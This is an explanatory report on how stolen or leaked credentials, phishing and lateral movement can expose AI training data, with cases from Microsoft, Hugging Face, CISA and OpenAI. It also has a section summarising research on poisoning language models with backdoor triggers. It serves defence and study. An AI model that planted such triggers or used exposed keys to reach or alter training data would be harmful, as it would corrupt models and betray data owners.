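# Credential theft, phishing and lateral movement as routes to AI training data

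## Where training data is kept and which credentials open it

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. For a large language model, it starts with trillions of words of text and code, and also includes examples people wrote for the model and their ratings of its answers. Companies keep this material on ordinary computer systems, often rented from a cloud provider, and protect it with passwords, keys and permissions, much as they protect payroll records or source code. A credential is anything that proves an identity to such a system. A thief with a working credential may not need to break any software, since the system cannot easily distinguish the thief from the owner.

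*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, uses a US intelligence community definition of data security that covers unauthorised access, discovery, use, modification and destruction, so copying is only one of the concerns. The guidance treats basic cybersecurity for every dataset involved as the foundation of AI data security, so a newcomer mostly needs to know here how logins and permissions work in general.

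### What the data consists of

European law has produced the best public lists of what goes into a model. Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sorts data by origin: free public datasets, licensed collections, other private datasets, pages the company crawled itself, user data, and synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models. A catch-all category includes datasets that people labelled on commission.

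OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or piece of a word). Both list Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, as a source. Its crawl for August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes before compression. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) gives a plain web address for downloading it, so nobody needs to steal it. The same is not true of the dataset a laboratory makes from it by filtering, removing duplicates and choosing how much of each source to use. The European form does not ask for the exact mix, and the Commission treats the way companies curate their data as commercially sensitive.

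Access to licensed and private collections is restricted from the start. OpenAI describes partnerships that give it access to non-public archives and metadata. Anthropic reports commercial licences for text and images, and its *Model training notice* also lists physical texts and non-public datasets obtained from businesses. Neither company names the suppliers of its private datasets, and the form requires names only where they are already public.

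Companies also train on material that people produce for the purpose. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that it worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of real knowledge work. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for better answers. Preference data records which of several answers a person or another model rated higher. These sets are tiny compared with a web crawl, but they cost far more per page, and a competitor who read them would learn what the company is trying to teach its models. Both companies also train on some conversations with users, subject to the users' settings or consent, and people put private information in those conversations.

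A fine-tuning set is a smaller collection of data used to adapt an existing model to a particular job. It often belongs to a customer. An insurer's set, for example, might contain past claims letters and the replies its staff sent. The European form excludes customers' fine-tuning data from its user-data section, so readers of the public summaries would hardly know it exists.

Evaluation answers, the answer keys for tests of a model, are a borderline case. A model should never learn from them, because a test stops measuring anything once its answers are in the training data. But they tend to be stored near training data, and the same credentials often open both. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a small example, a set of questions about company data that OpenAI uses to grade an internal AI tool. Each question comes with a hand-written database query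 that returns the right result.

### Where it sits

It is harder to find out where training data is stored than what it contains. The European form has no field for storage, so this section relies on companies' engineering posts and cloud providers' manuals, and otherwise on usual practice in this kind of work.

Large files are mostly kept in cloud storage, in containers called buckets. A bucket can be public, as Common Crawl's is, or restricted to named accounts. Material that staff want to search and count goes into a data warehouse, a database built for querying very large tables. OpenAI's data platform includes a warehouse, and Xu and colleagues put the platform at more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets, about 1,500 times the size of the August web crawl. The company's data team once moved 600 petabytes and 90,000 tables from one cloud to another in two months, according to ByteByteGo's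 *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*.

That platform serves the whole company, and Xu and colleagues do not say how much of it feeds training. Their examples concern user numbers and product launches. Its user count is still a useful indication of how many people hold a login to such a system. The platform has more than 3,500 internal users, according to the post. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, Emma Tang, who runs the platform, said that over 4,000 of about 5,000 employees use the data tools. Each can query only the tables their own permissions cover.

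Training data is also stored outside the laboratory. Doctors or programmers hired by a vendor to write examples normally type them into the vendor's platform, so the vendor has a copy before the laboratory does and may keep it long afterwards. Licensed archives start out on the publisher's servers. A company that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service stores its examples somewhere the service can fetch them.

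Processing jobs, the automated programs that clean, filter, convert and load data, are easy to overlook. While one runs, it has both a working copy of the data and the credentials to get more. Researchers also copy samples to their own machines so they can check a few thousand examples for problems with the dataset. A researcher's laptop may hold very little data, but it usually has several logins stored on it.

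### Authentication, authorisation and the main credentials

Authentication checks who is requesting access. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the process in which someone proves possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. Authorisation is the decision to grant access once that person's identity has been verified. A contractor who rates chatbot answers may be able to log in but not open the licensed news archive, because their account does not have permission.

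A stolen credential only gets a thief past authentication. The thief can then do whatever the real owner had permission to do, which might range from almost nothing to almost everything.

NIST keeps the word "credential" for the record that binds an identity to a means of logging in. Most security writing uses it more loosely, for the password or key as well, and these are the ones that matter most for training data:

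| Credential | What it is | Who or what usually holds it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Characters that a person knows or a browser saves | Staff, contractors | The owner changes it |
| Session token | Proof of a recent login, which the browser shows with every later request | A browser or app | Logout or expiry |
| API key | A long string that a program sends when it calls another service | Scripts, applications, jobs | Expiry, if it has a date, or cancellation |
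| Signed sharing link | A web address that contains its own proof of permission | Anyone with the address | Its expiry date, or cancellation of the key behind it |
| Cloud role | A set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task | Jobs, servers, sometimes staff | An administrator changes the role; the temporary keys it issues lapse by themselves |
| Publishing token | Permission to release new versions of a software package | Developers, automated build jobs | Expiry or cancellation |

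Session tokens save people from logging in again on every page. After login, the browser receives a secret that it presents with each later request, and anyone who copies the secret can use the session. Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides the password, but MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, a page in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that stolen session cookies get past some of these logins because the session has already passed the check.

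A signed sharing link requires no login. The URL itself grants access, so anyone who finds it in a forwarded email or on a public web page has the same access as the intended recipient. A publishing token may not open any dataset, but an attacker can use it to release a malicious version of a package, which then runs inside the systems of organisations that install it, alongside their credentials. This is called a supply-chain attack.

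Much data processing depends on cloud roles, and Amazon's fine-tuning service is a well-documented example. According to AWS's *Model customization access and security*, the service needs a role to reach the bucket that holds the customer's training and validation data. AWS's *Create a service role for model customization* lists what the role includes: a statement of who may assume it, permission to read the training data and write the output, and, if the customer has encrypted the files, permission to decrypt them. Encryption protects the files if someone steals the disk, but not from an attacker acting under a role that can decrypt them.

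Read and write access are separate permissions, as in AWS's *Configure access to Amazon S3 buckets*. Read access is enough to copy a dataset. An attacker with write access can tamper with the data and, as the NSA guidance warns, change the behaviour of a model trained on it.

According to the same Amazon page, when a feature uses a role, the customer has to give the data permission to the role rather than to the user's own identity. An intruder who gets control of a job running under that role can therefore see everything the role can, even if the employee whose account let them in has never had permission to open any of it. OpenAI's internal data tool instead passes through each user's own permissions, so an intruder who takes over an employee's account there can see the tables that employee can.

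### Accounts that belong to programs

A machine identity is an account that belongs to a program, a server or an automated job. Work on training data relies heavily on these accounts. A crawler writes to storage, a filter reads the crawler's output, and a training run reads the filtered data. Each has to authenticate to the next system without a person there to log in.

An automated job also has no one to approve a login prompt on a phone. Okta's *The hidden threat in your stack* contrasts people, who can use multi-factor login or biometrics, with machine identities, which often rely on weaker methods. Okta sells identity software and has a reason to stress the risk, but the mechanism is clear without relying on its account. NIST's login guidelines treat the subject who logs in as a natural person, so they don't cover a nightly job.

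Machine identities also tend to have more access than they need. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives this as one reason the software-security group OWASP drew up a separate list of risks for them. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), a summary of that list, cites an Alliance report that attributed 37% of security incidents involving machine identities to excessive privileges. It singles out build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, package and publish software, as prime targets because they need extensive permissions to work.

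A laboratory could give every employee a strong login and still have an API key in a script that opens the same storage bucket with no second check. Staff can be fooled into giving up their credentials, but machine accounts are also a risk because they are numerous, have broad permissions and are rarely watched by the people who created them, who may have left.

### How intruders get credentials, and what limits the damage

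*Phishing* is deceiving a person into giving up a credential or running an attacker's program. For example, an engineer gets an email about an expiring password, follows the link to a copy of the company's login page, and types the password in. NIST limits the term to this fake-login version and classes other trickery as social engineering, but in ordinary use phishing covers both. A phishing-resistant login cryptographically ties the user's proof of identity to the genuine site, so a copy of the page receives nothing an attacker can reuse. NIST requires this protection to work "without reliance on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in.

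An *infostealer* is malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from an infected computer. For example, someone who rates answers for a data vendor might install a pirated game on the home computer they also use for work. An infostealer hidden in the game then sends the attacker everything saved in the browser, including the login for the vendor's platform. Someone else may buy that login months later and use it.

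*Lateral movement* means going from the first system entered to others, usually with credentials found along the way. For example, an intruder in an employee's mailbox might find the password for a shared database and use it to log in. MITRE notes that using legitimate credentials with tools already on the network may be stealthier than bringing in other software. MITRE also lists internal phishing, in which a message is easier to believe because it comes from a colleague's real account.

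Two practices limit what an intruder can do with stolen credentials. The first, *least privilege*, gives each person or program only the access its task needs, so a contractor who rates medical answers can open only the queue of medical answers. The second applies the same idea to networks. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* describes a fine-tuning job on a private network connected to the training data but not to the internet, which leaves an intruder inside the job with fewer places to send a copy of the data.

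*Rotation* is replacing a credential and cancelling the old one, which otherwise keeps working. If a developer pastes an API key into a script and later leaves the company, the key can still work after the developer's account is closed, until somebody rotates it. NIST distinguishes short-term secrets, which a thief can use only for a limited time, from long-term ones, which work until someone resets them by hand. People often don't reset them. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*, a vendor's article, cites a 2026 report by the secret-scanning company GitGuardian, in which 64% of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 were still valid in early 2026.

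### The reach of one laptop token

A credential's reach is everything it opens, either directly or through other credentials it gives access to. A hypothetical laboratory with 40 datasets shows why indirect access matters.

An engineer's laptop stores a token that allows changes to one code repository, where a team keeps a program and its history. Whenever the code changes, a build job tests and packages it. The tests use real data, so a colleague gave the build job a cloud role. To save trouble later, the colleague gave that role read access to 30 of the 40 datasets.

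An infostealer copies the token. On paper the token opens no datasets, and an administrator who looked up its permissions would find a single repository. But the build job runs whatever code is in the repository, and it runs that code under the role. The intruder changes the code and the path is complete:

laptop token → repository → build job → cloud role → 30 datasets

The token opens one repository and 30 of the laboratory's 40 datasets. The role has no permission for the other 10. It has read-only access, so the intruder can copy the 30 datasets but cannot alter them.

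Now suppose that, before any of this, someone checks which datasets the tests really use, finds that the answer is 2, and takes the other 28 off the role. The infostealer copies the same token from the same laptop and the intruder goes through the same steps:

laptop token → repository → build job → cloud role → 2 datasets

An attacker who compromises the engineer's laptop can now reach 5% of the datasets, down from 75%. A count of successful break-ins would not show this improvement, because the laptop is as easy to compromise as before, the engineer is no more careful, and the login is no stronger.

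The calculation holds only if the intruder has no other path to the data. If the repository also contains an old settings file with a password for the data warehouse, and the warehouse holds all 40 datasets, an intruder with the laptop token can reach all 40 whether or not the role is restricted. The count also doesn't measure value, and the 2 datasets that the tests need could be the expert-written ones that cost the most.

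Narrow roles take more work to set up and maintain, which probably explains why broad ones are common. Somebody has to work out which datasets the job needs, and when the team adds a test that uses a third dataset, the build fails until an administrator grants access. A role that can read 30 datasets rarely causes a failure like this, so nobody has a reason to review it.

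## Keys left in public: Microsoft's storage link and the Hugging Face tokens

The intruder who took the engineer's laptop token first had to get malware onto the laptop, but many credentials are easier to get. Programmers regularly publish working keys by accident, often on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, where anybody can search what they have posted. Security companies search it too, partly to find customers, and much of what the public knows about leaked keys comes from them. They can show that a key was exposed, meaning that a stranger could have used it, but it is often not publicly known whether a stranger did, or what they took.

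### Microsoft's storage link

In June 2023 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, were scanning the internet for badly configured storage. They found a GitHub repository where Microsoft's AI research division shared code and models for image recognition. Its instructions gave a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private files. These included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees.

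Wiz describes the public files as training data in its summary, but the repository offered finished models, and neither company lists training data among the private files. The backups matter here mostly because they contained passwords and keys, each of which could have given access to other systems. Microsoft (2023) says the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It does not explain how that fits with the passwords Wiz found, but it describes both employees as former staff, so perhaps the passwords no longer worked.

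The link was a signed sharing link, which Azure calls a shared access signature. To create the kind Microsoft's researchers used, a user chooses how much it covers (from one file to a whole account), what its holder may do (from reading only to full control) and when it expires. The user's browser then fetches the storage account's master secret, called the account key, and signs those choices with it.

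Because the signing happens in the browser, Azure has no record that the link exists, and an administrator who inspects the account sees a private account. A link leaves traces in usage logs only after somebody has used it, and only if an administrator has turned on logging for that account, which costs extra. Azure also cannot revoke a single link of this type, so the owner has to replace the account key, which breaks every other link signed with it. Without a list of those links, the owner cannot be sure in advance what will stop working.

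Microsoft's researchers shared a link that gave about as much access as the system allows. Anyone who had it could read, overwrite and delete files across the whole storage account until October 2051. Microsoft recommends that such links last an hour or less. According to Wiz's timeline, the link first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021, and someone extended it by 30 years on 6 October 2021. Presumably the downloads had just stopped working, and whoever fixed them wanted to avoid having to renew the link again.

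Microsoft's scanner, which rechecks the company's public repositories for secrets, had found the link, but somebody wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft cancelled the link on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it and almost three years after it first appeared. Neither company reports that anyone besides Wiz used it, but neither says that logs rule this out. If logging was off, there may be no way to find out.

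Wiz recommends keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate storage account. Had Microsoft's researchers done so, their mistakes with the link would not have exposed anything private, but the write permission would still have put people who downloaded the models at risk.

### The Hugging Face tokens

Hugging Face is a site where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. By late 2023 it held more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets. Programs log in to it with API tokens, which developers sometimes paste into code they then publish. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes how the security company Lasso searched for these tokens in November 2023.

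Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a token. GitHub displayed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so the team ran many narrower searches until it could see them all. It then submitted each token to a Hugging Face service that returns the owner's name and organisations and the token's permissions. Lasso found 1,681 tokens that still worked.

The tokens gave Lasso access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of the tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could change an organisation's files. Lasso had full control over the accounts behind the well-known open models Llama 2 (Meta), Bloom (BigScience) and Pythia (EleutherAI). To show that the access was real, the team created a model page called "test" in Meta's account. Lasso also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads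 a month.

The figures for read access are harder to interpret. Lanyado writes that the team could "steal" (the quotation marks are Lanyado's) more than 10,000 private models, which were associated with more than 2,500 datasets. Lanyado does not say how many of those datasets were private, so the 2,500 is not a count of exposed private training sets.

Some companies forbid outsiders from testing keys in this way. Microsoft's rules, as the security company Trend Micro quotes them, prohibit researchers from using a token to open data that is not their own, and invite them to report a suspicious link without trying it. The rules protect the data, but a researcher who follows them may not learn what a key would have opened.

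Hugging Face had announced the end of an older type of token that belonged to whole organisations, and its software library rejected these tokens. Its servers still accepted them for reading, however, and Lasso found several and used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware were among the organisations that cancelled their exposed tokens on the day they heard. Lanyado reports no misuse by anyone else, though Lasso, as an outside company, would have had little chance of seeing any.

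### What write access adds

An intruder who only copies a dataset leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may never notice, and nobody can retrieve the copy. An intruder with write access can also delete, replace or edit files. Deletion is probably the least harmful of these, because the owner will notice and can restore a backup. A small edit can stay in place for years, and everyone who downloads the dataset in the meantime gets the edited version.

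Microsoft's link would have allowed a fairly simple attack of this kind. The model files were in a format that can contain code, which runs when someone loads the file. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models, and other researchers who downloaded them from Microsoft's page and loaded them would have run that code on machines that held their own credentials. Wiz describes this attack as possible and reports no sign that anyone carried it out.

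Data poisoning is a subtler attack, in which an attacker adds or edits training examples so that a model learns a behaviour the attacker has chosen. Often this is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because even a small share of their training data is a lot of text.

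*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used the standard amount of text for each size, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

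The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

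With 100 documents the backdoor did not take hold reliably at any size. With 250 it worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the old assumption and the new result compare like this:

0.1% of 260 billion tokens = 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents

250 documents = 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of 260 billion

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

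The study does not show that 250 documents would put a dangerous backdoor into a commercial chatbot. In the main experiment, the backdoor only made the models produce nonsense. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to instil more complex behaviours, such as getting past a model's safety training. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the 10 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic give as a minimum for the models in their public summaries. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

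The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, which would probably be the hardest step for a real attacker. Anthropic argues that writing enough documents is easier for attackers than getting particular documents into a company's training set. An attacker with a write token for a popular dataset can add poisoned documents directly, instead of posting them on the open web and hoping that a crawler collects them and no filter removes them. For people who train on public data, this makes Lasso's 14 datasets more worrying than its 10,000 private models, although a maintainer who compares versions could still catch the change.

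### Leaked keys in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and most of the large companies in Lasso's scan fixed their leaks within days, but newer scans suggest that leaks have remained common. In late 2025, Wiz looked for secrets from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of those with a presence on GitHub had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. The smallest of the companies that leaked had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

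Wiz searched more thoroughly than most scanners do, covering old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, automated job logs and employees' personal pages. A programmer who removes a key from a file may not realise that anyone can still read the previous version. At one company, which Wiz does not name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and those keys exposed the training data of many private models.

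Keys left in public can give access to private training data, and in these cases no second step was needed. Wiz does not report that anyone else found the keys. Almost half of the messages Wiz sent to warn the companies got no response or never reached them.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets leaked on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it has an interest in large numbers. About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, up 81%. Code written with AI assistants contributed to the increase. In 2025, 3.2% of changes co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked a secret, about double the average for public GitHub. By December the tool's rate had fallen to roughly that of human programmers.

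The total includes many strings that GitGuardian never tested, so it is a poor measure of how many credentials worked. The company's retests are more useful. Of the credentials confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% (the figure Aembit cited) still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026. A year earlier the share was nearly 70%. GitGuardian does not say how many credentials it retested or what they gave access to, and it estimates that about a tenth of working secrets could do little harm.

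GitGuardian also found that 77% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2025 still worked, compared with 70% from 2024 and 66% from 2023. If the years are comparable, owners who cancel a leaked key mostly do so within about a year, and a key that lasts that long is likely to last several more years.

GitGuardian attributes this to the difficulty of rotating keys. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories and a supplier's settings. A team that cancels it before finding every copy will break something, while leaving it active causes no immediate disruption.

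GitHub has tried to prevent leaks with push protection, which blocks an upload when it detects a secret. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 500,000 working credentials in public repositories, roughly 200,000 of which appeared after GitHub turned push protection on by default. The filter only blocks keys in formats it can detect. GitGuardian says keys from newer AI providers are more likely to get through, and found 113,000 new ones for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in 2025.

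GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and attributes the difference to programmers taking less care where they don't expect outsiders. An intruder who gets inside can collect those secrets, and so can malicious software, as happened in the 2026 attacks involving the security scanner Trivy. Exposed logins also contributed to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

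### A contractor's keys to US government systems

Contractors can leak their clients' keys along with their own. GitGuardian traced 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers at 13 consulting firms. One such case, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organisations on computer security, came to light in May 2026. No one has reported AI training data among the leaked files, but the case shows what happens when an organisation has to cancel many keys quickly.

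KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that a CISA contractor had kept a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA" since November 2025. One file contained administrator keys for three accounts on Amazon's cloud for government customers. Another listed plain-text user names and passwords for dozens of internal systems. The contractor had switched off GitHub's protection against publishing secrets. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the files, suspected the contractor was using the repository to move work between an office laptop and a home computer.

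Caturegli checked the cloud keys and found that they worked and gave a high level of privilege. The repository also held logins for CISA's internal store of the packages it uses to build software. Caturegli pointed out that an intruder could hide a backdoor in one of those packages, and CISA would then spread the backdoor each time it built new software. As with the laptop token, an intruder could have reached more than the accounts that the keys opened directly.

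GitGuardian's automatic system had sent nine warnings, and nobody had answered. A GitGuardian researcher contacted KrebsOnSecurity on 15 May, and the repository went offline soon afterwards, but the cloud keys kept working for another 48 hours. A week after the first alert, according to KrebsOnSecurity, CISA was still struggling to cancel the leaked credentials. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the agency took its entire development environment offline and changed every credential in the environments the contractor could reach, including credentials unconnected to the leak.

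CISA published its own account in July. In *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, Werntz and Libbey urge other organisations to maintain well-tested ways of managing keys. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the agency blamed the slow key rotation on the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. CISA's incident plan had not covered GitHub or other cloud services.

CISA also concluded that the "leaked credentials were not used outside of CISA's environment" and that the leak exposed no customer or mission data. Caturegli, an outsider, had tried the keys, so the first claim may mean that nobody used them to get into systems other than CISA's own, or the agency may not have been counting researchers. CISA had detailed logs to support its conclusion that nobody had taken important data. Microsoft cited no such logs when it described its storage link in 2023.

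## Phishing of AI company staff, and experiments on what stops it

An intruder who finds no working key in public can try to get one from an employee. Several groups have tried this on people who work in AI. No known theft of training data has resulted from these campaigns, although companies have more reason to publish the attempts they stopped than the ones they missed. The defences are easier to judge, because researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of office workers.

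### Emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024

In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint noticed a phishing campaign against American AI experts. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes an email about an AI tool, sent from a free account with a compressed file attached. Anyone who opened the file would have seen a document while malware called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. SugarGh0st lets its operator run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

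Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but it was probably OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (October 2024) describes emails carrying the same malware to some OpenAI employees, and credits Proofpoint for a picture of one of the emails. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help.

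The two companies differ in how firmly they attribute the emails. Researchers had linked the malware to Chinese-speaking operators, and Proofpoint had no further intelligence to strengthen that link. It could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence, but thought the senders were likely after non-public information about generative AI. OpenAI calls the group a "suspected China-based adversary", based on the assessment of a source it does not name. Proofpoint also notes that the campaign coincided with a news report of 8 May about American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. But it lists the malicious file as first seen that same day, so the report can hardly have prompted the campaign.

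OpenAI learned of the emails from a tip. Its security team contacted the employees believed to be targets and found that existing filters had stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. But the group had also written to personal addresses, where a company does not normally control the filters. OpenAI says the attempts failed but does not explain what happened to the emails sent to those addresses. A home computer can hold saved work logins, as in the example of the data rater with the pirated game, so attackers may find it easier to get in through a personal inbox.

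OpenAI also banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to the group. The users had asked for variations on a job recruitment message and for themes that would interest government employees. OpenAI judged that the answers gave them nothing they could not have found in public sources.

In early 2023, before these emails, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's products and technologies, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The hacker took details of how the technology was designed, but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties. Nobody has published how the hacker got in, so the case is not evidence about phishing, though it is sometimes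 mentioned alongside these emails.

### The Mixpanel breach

An attacker can also phish a supplier. In November 2025, OpenAI was using Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how developers used the website for its API, which lets other companies' programs call OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems, then exported a dataset about OpenAI's customers.

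OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the dataset may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user and organisation IDs. The dataset contained no passwords, API keys, session tokens, payment details or conversations with OpenAI's models. OpenAI first described the people affected as API users, then added in December that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site.

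The stolen data did not by itself give access to anything, and OpenAI told customers that they did not need to change passwords or keys. But a phisher could use it to find people who are likely to hold API keys and to write them convincing messages. A developer might be suspicious of a general warning about "your account", but less so of one that includes their name and their organisation's identification number. People don't usually treat that number as a secret, but it makes the message look as if it came from OpenAI. If the developer then gives up an API key, the phisher may be able to open the organisation's fine-tuning files, depending on the key's permissions.

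Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (the accounts differ by a day) and gave OpenAI a copy of the dataset on 25 November. Until then, OpenAI did not know exactly which people the attackers could write to. OpenAI began warning customers after it received the copy, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The damage would have been worse if Mixpanel had held a credential for OpenAI's systems, as some suppliers do for their customers.

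### Fake colleagues, recruiters and help desks in 2026

On 1 October 2026 Proofpoint reported another very small campaign, this time against AI policy experts. The senders proposed collaborations on AI by email, then directed their targets to websites that stole passwords (Reuters, *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts*, 2026). The emails went to fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. The senders posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee (Stan, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, 2026). The passwords were for Microsoft 365, the office service many companies use for email and files (Mascellino, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, 2026).

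*State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attackers were apparently trying to learn about American AI strategy and regulation. A policy expert's mailbox is unlikely to contain a dataset, but it does contain real conversations with people at AI laboratories, and an intruder who controls the mailbox can reply to them from the expert's genuine address.

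Attackers now also commonly use AI companies' names as bait. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot, and stresses that the services were not compromised. In November, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* reported that attackers had used fake invitations to steal corporate logins. Most of these campaigns seem to target people interested in AI, who far outnumber those who build it.

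Attackers could plausibly reach AI developers by posing as recruiters, since these developers receive many genuine offers. Somebody considering a new job is also unlikely to ask their employer's security team whether an offer looks real, and will probably reply from a personal account. The Hacker News' *CTM360 Uncovers Over 3,000 Recruitment Phishing URLs* (2026) covers a campaign of this type, though it did not specifically target AI staff. The fake job sites displayed what looked like a separate login window for Google or Facebook. The window was actually part of the page, so the attackers could draw any address at the top of it, and an applicant who checked the address would have been reassured.

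*The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) summarises Google's analysis of another group, which rings employees on their personal mobile phones. The caller claims to be from the IT department, appears to be ringing from the real help desk's number, and tells the employee to complete a security upgrade that day on a fake login page. Email filters cannot catch these calls. Google counted about $10.7 million in Bitcoin payments to wallets linked to the group between January and mid-May. The group's targets in June included technology firms, and by July it had moved on to private equity firms, law firms and credit rating agencies. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes similar calls to executives, in which the attackers steal login sessions and then extort money over the data they take.

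A hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people from Odido, a Dutch telephone company, after phoning a customer support agent and sending them to a phishing page (Whittaker, 2026, *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal*). Troy Hunt, who runs a well-known register of data breaches, commented, "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." No AI laboratory appears to have reported a breach by telephone, but the method doesn't depend on what the victim's company does.

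### Whether training helps

Companies commonly respond to phishing by training their staff. Many use simulated phishing, sending employees harmless imitations that take anyone who clicks the link to a page of advice. The best recent test of this training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses the results of sending ten different imitation emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023, with each person receiving one a month.

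The hospital randomly assigned its staff to five groups of nearly 4,000 people each. Four groups got different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the fifth, the control group, got an ordinary error message. Over the ten emails, the control group's failure rate averaged about 13.8%. The trained groups' average was 1.7 percentage points lower, so training prevented roughly one click in eight.

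The choice of email made a much larger difference. A request to change their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while an email about a supposed change to the holiday policy got 30.8%. The four trained groups did about as badly on the holiday email as the control group. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month.

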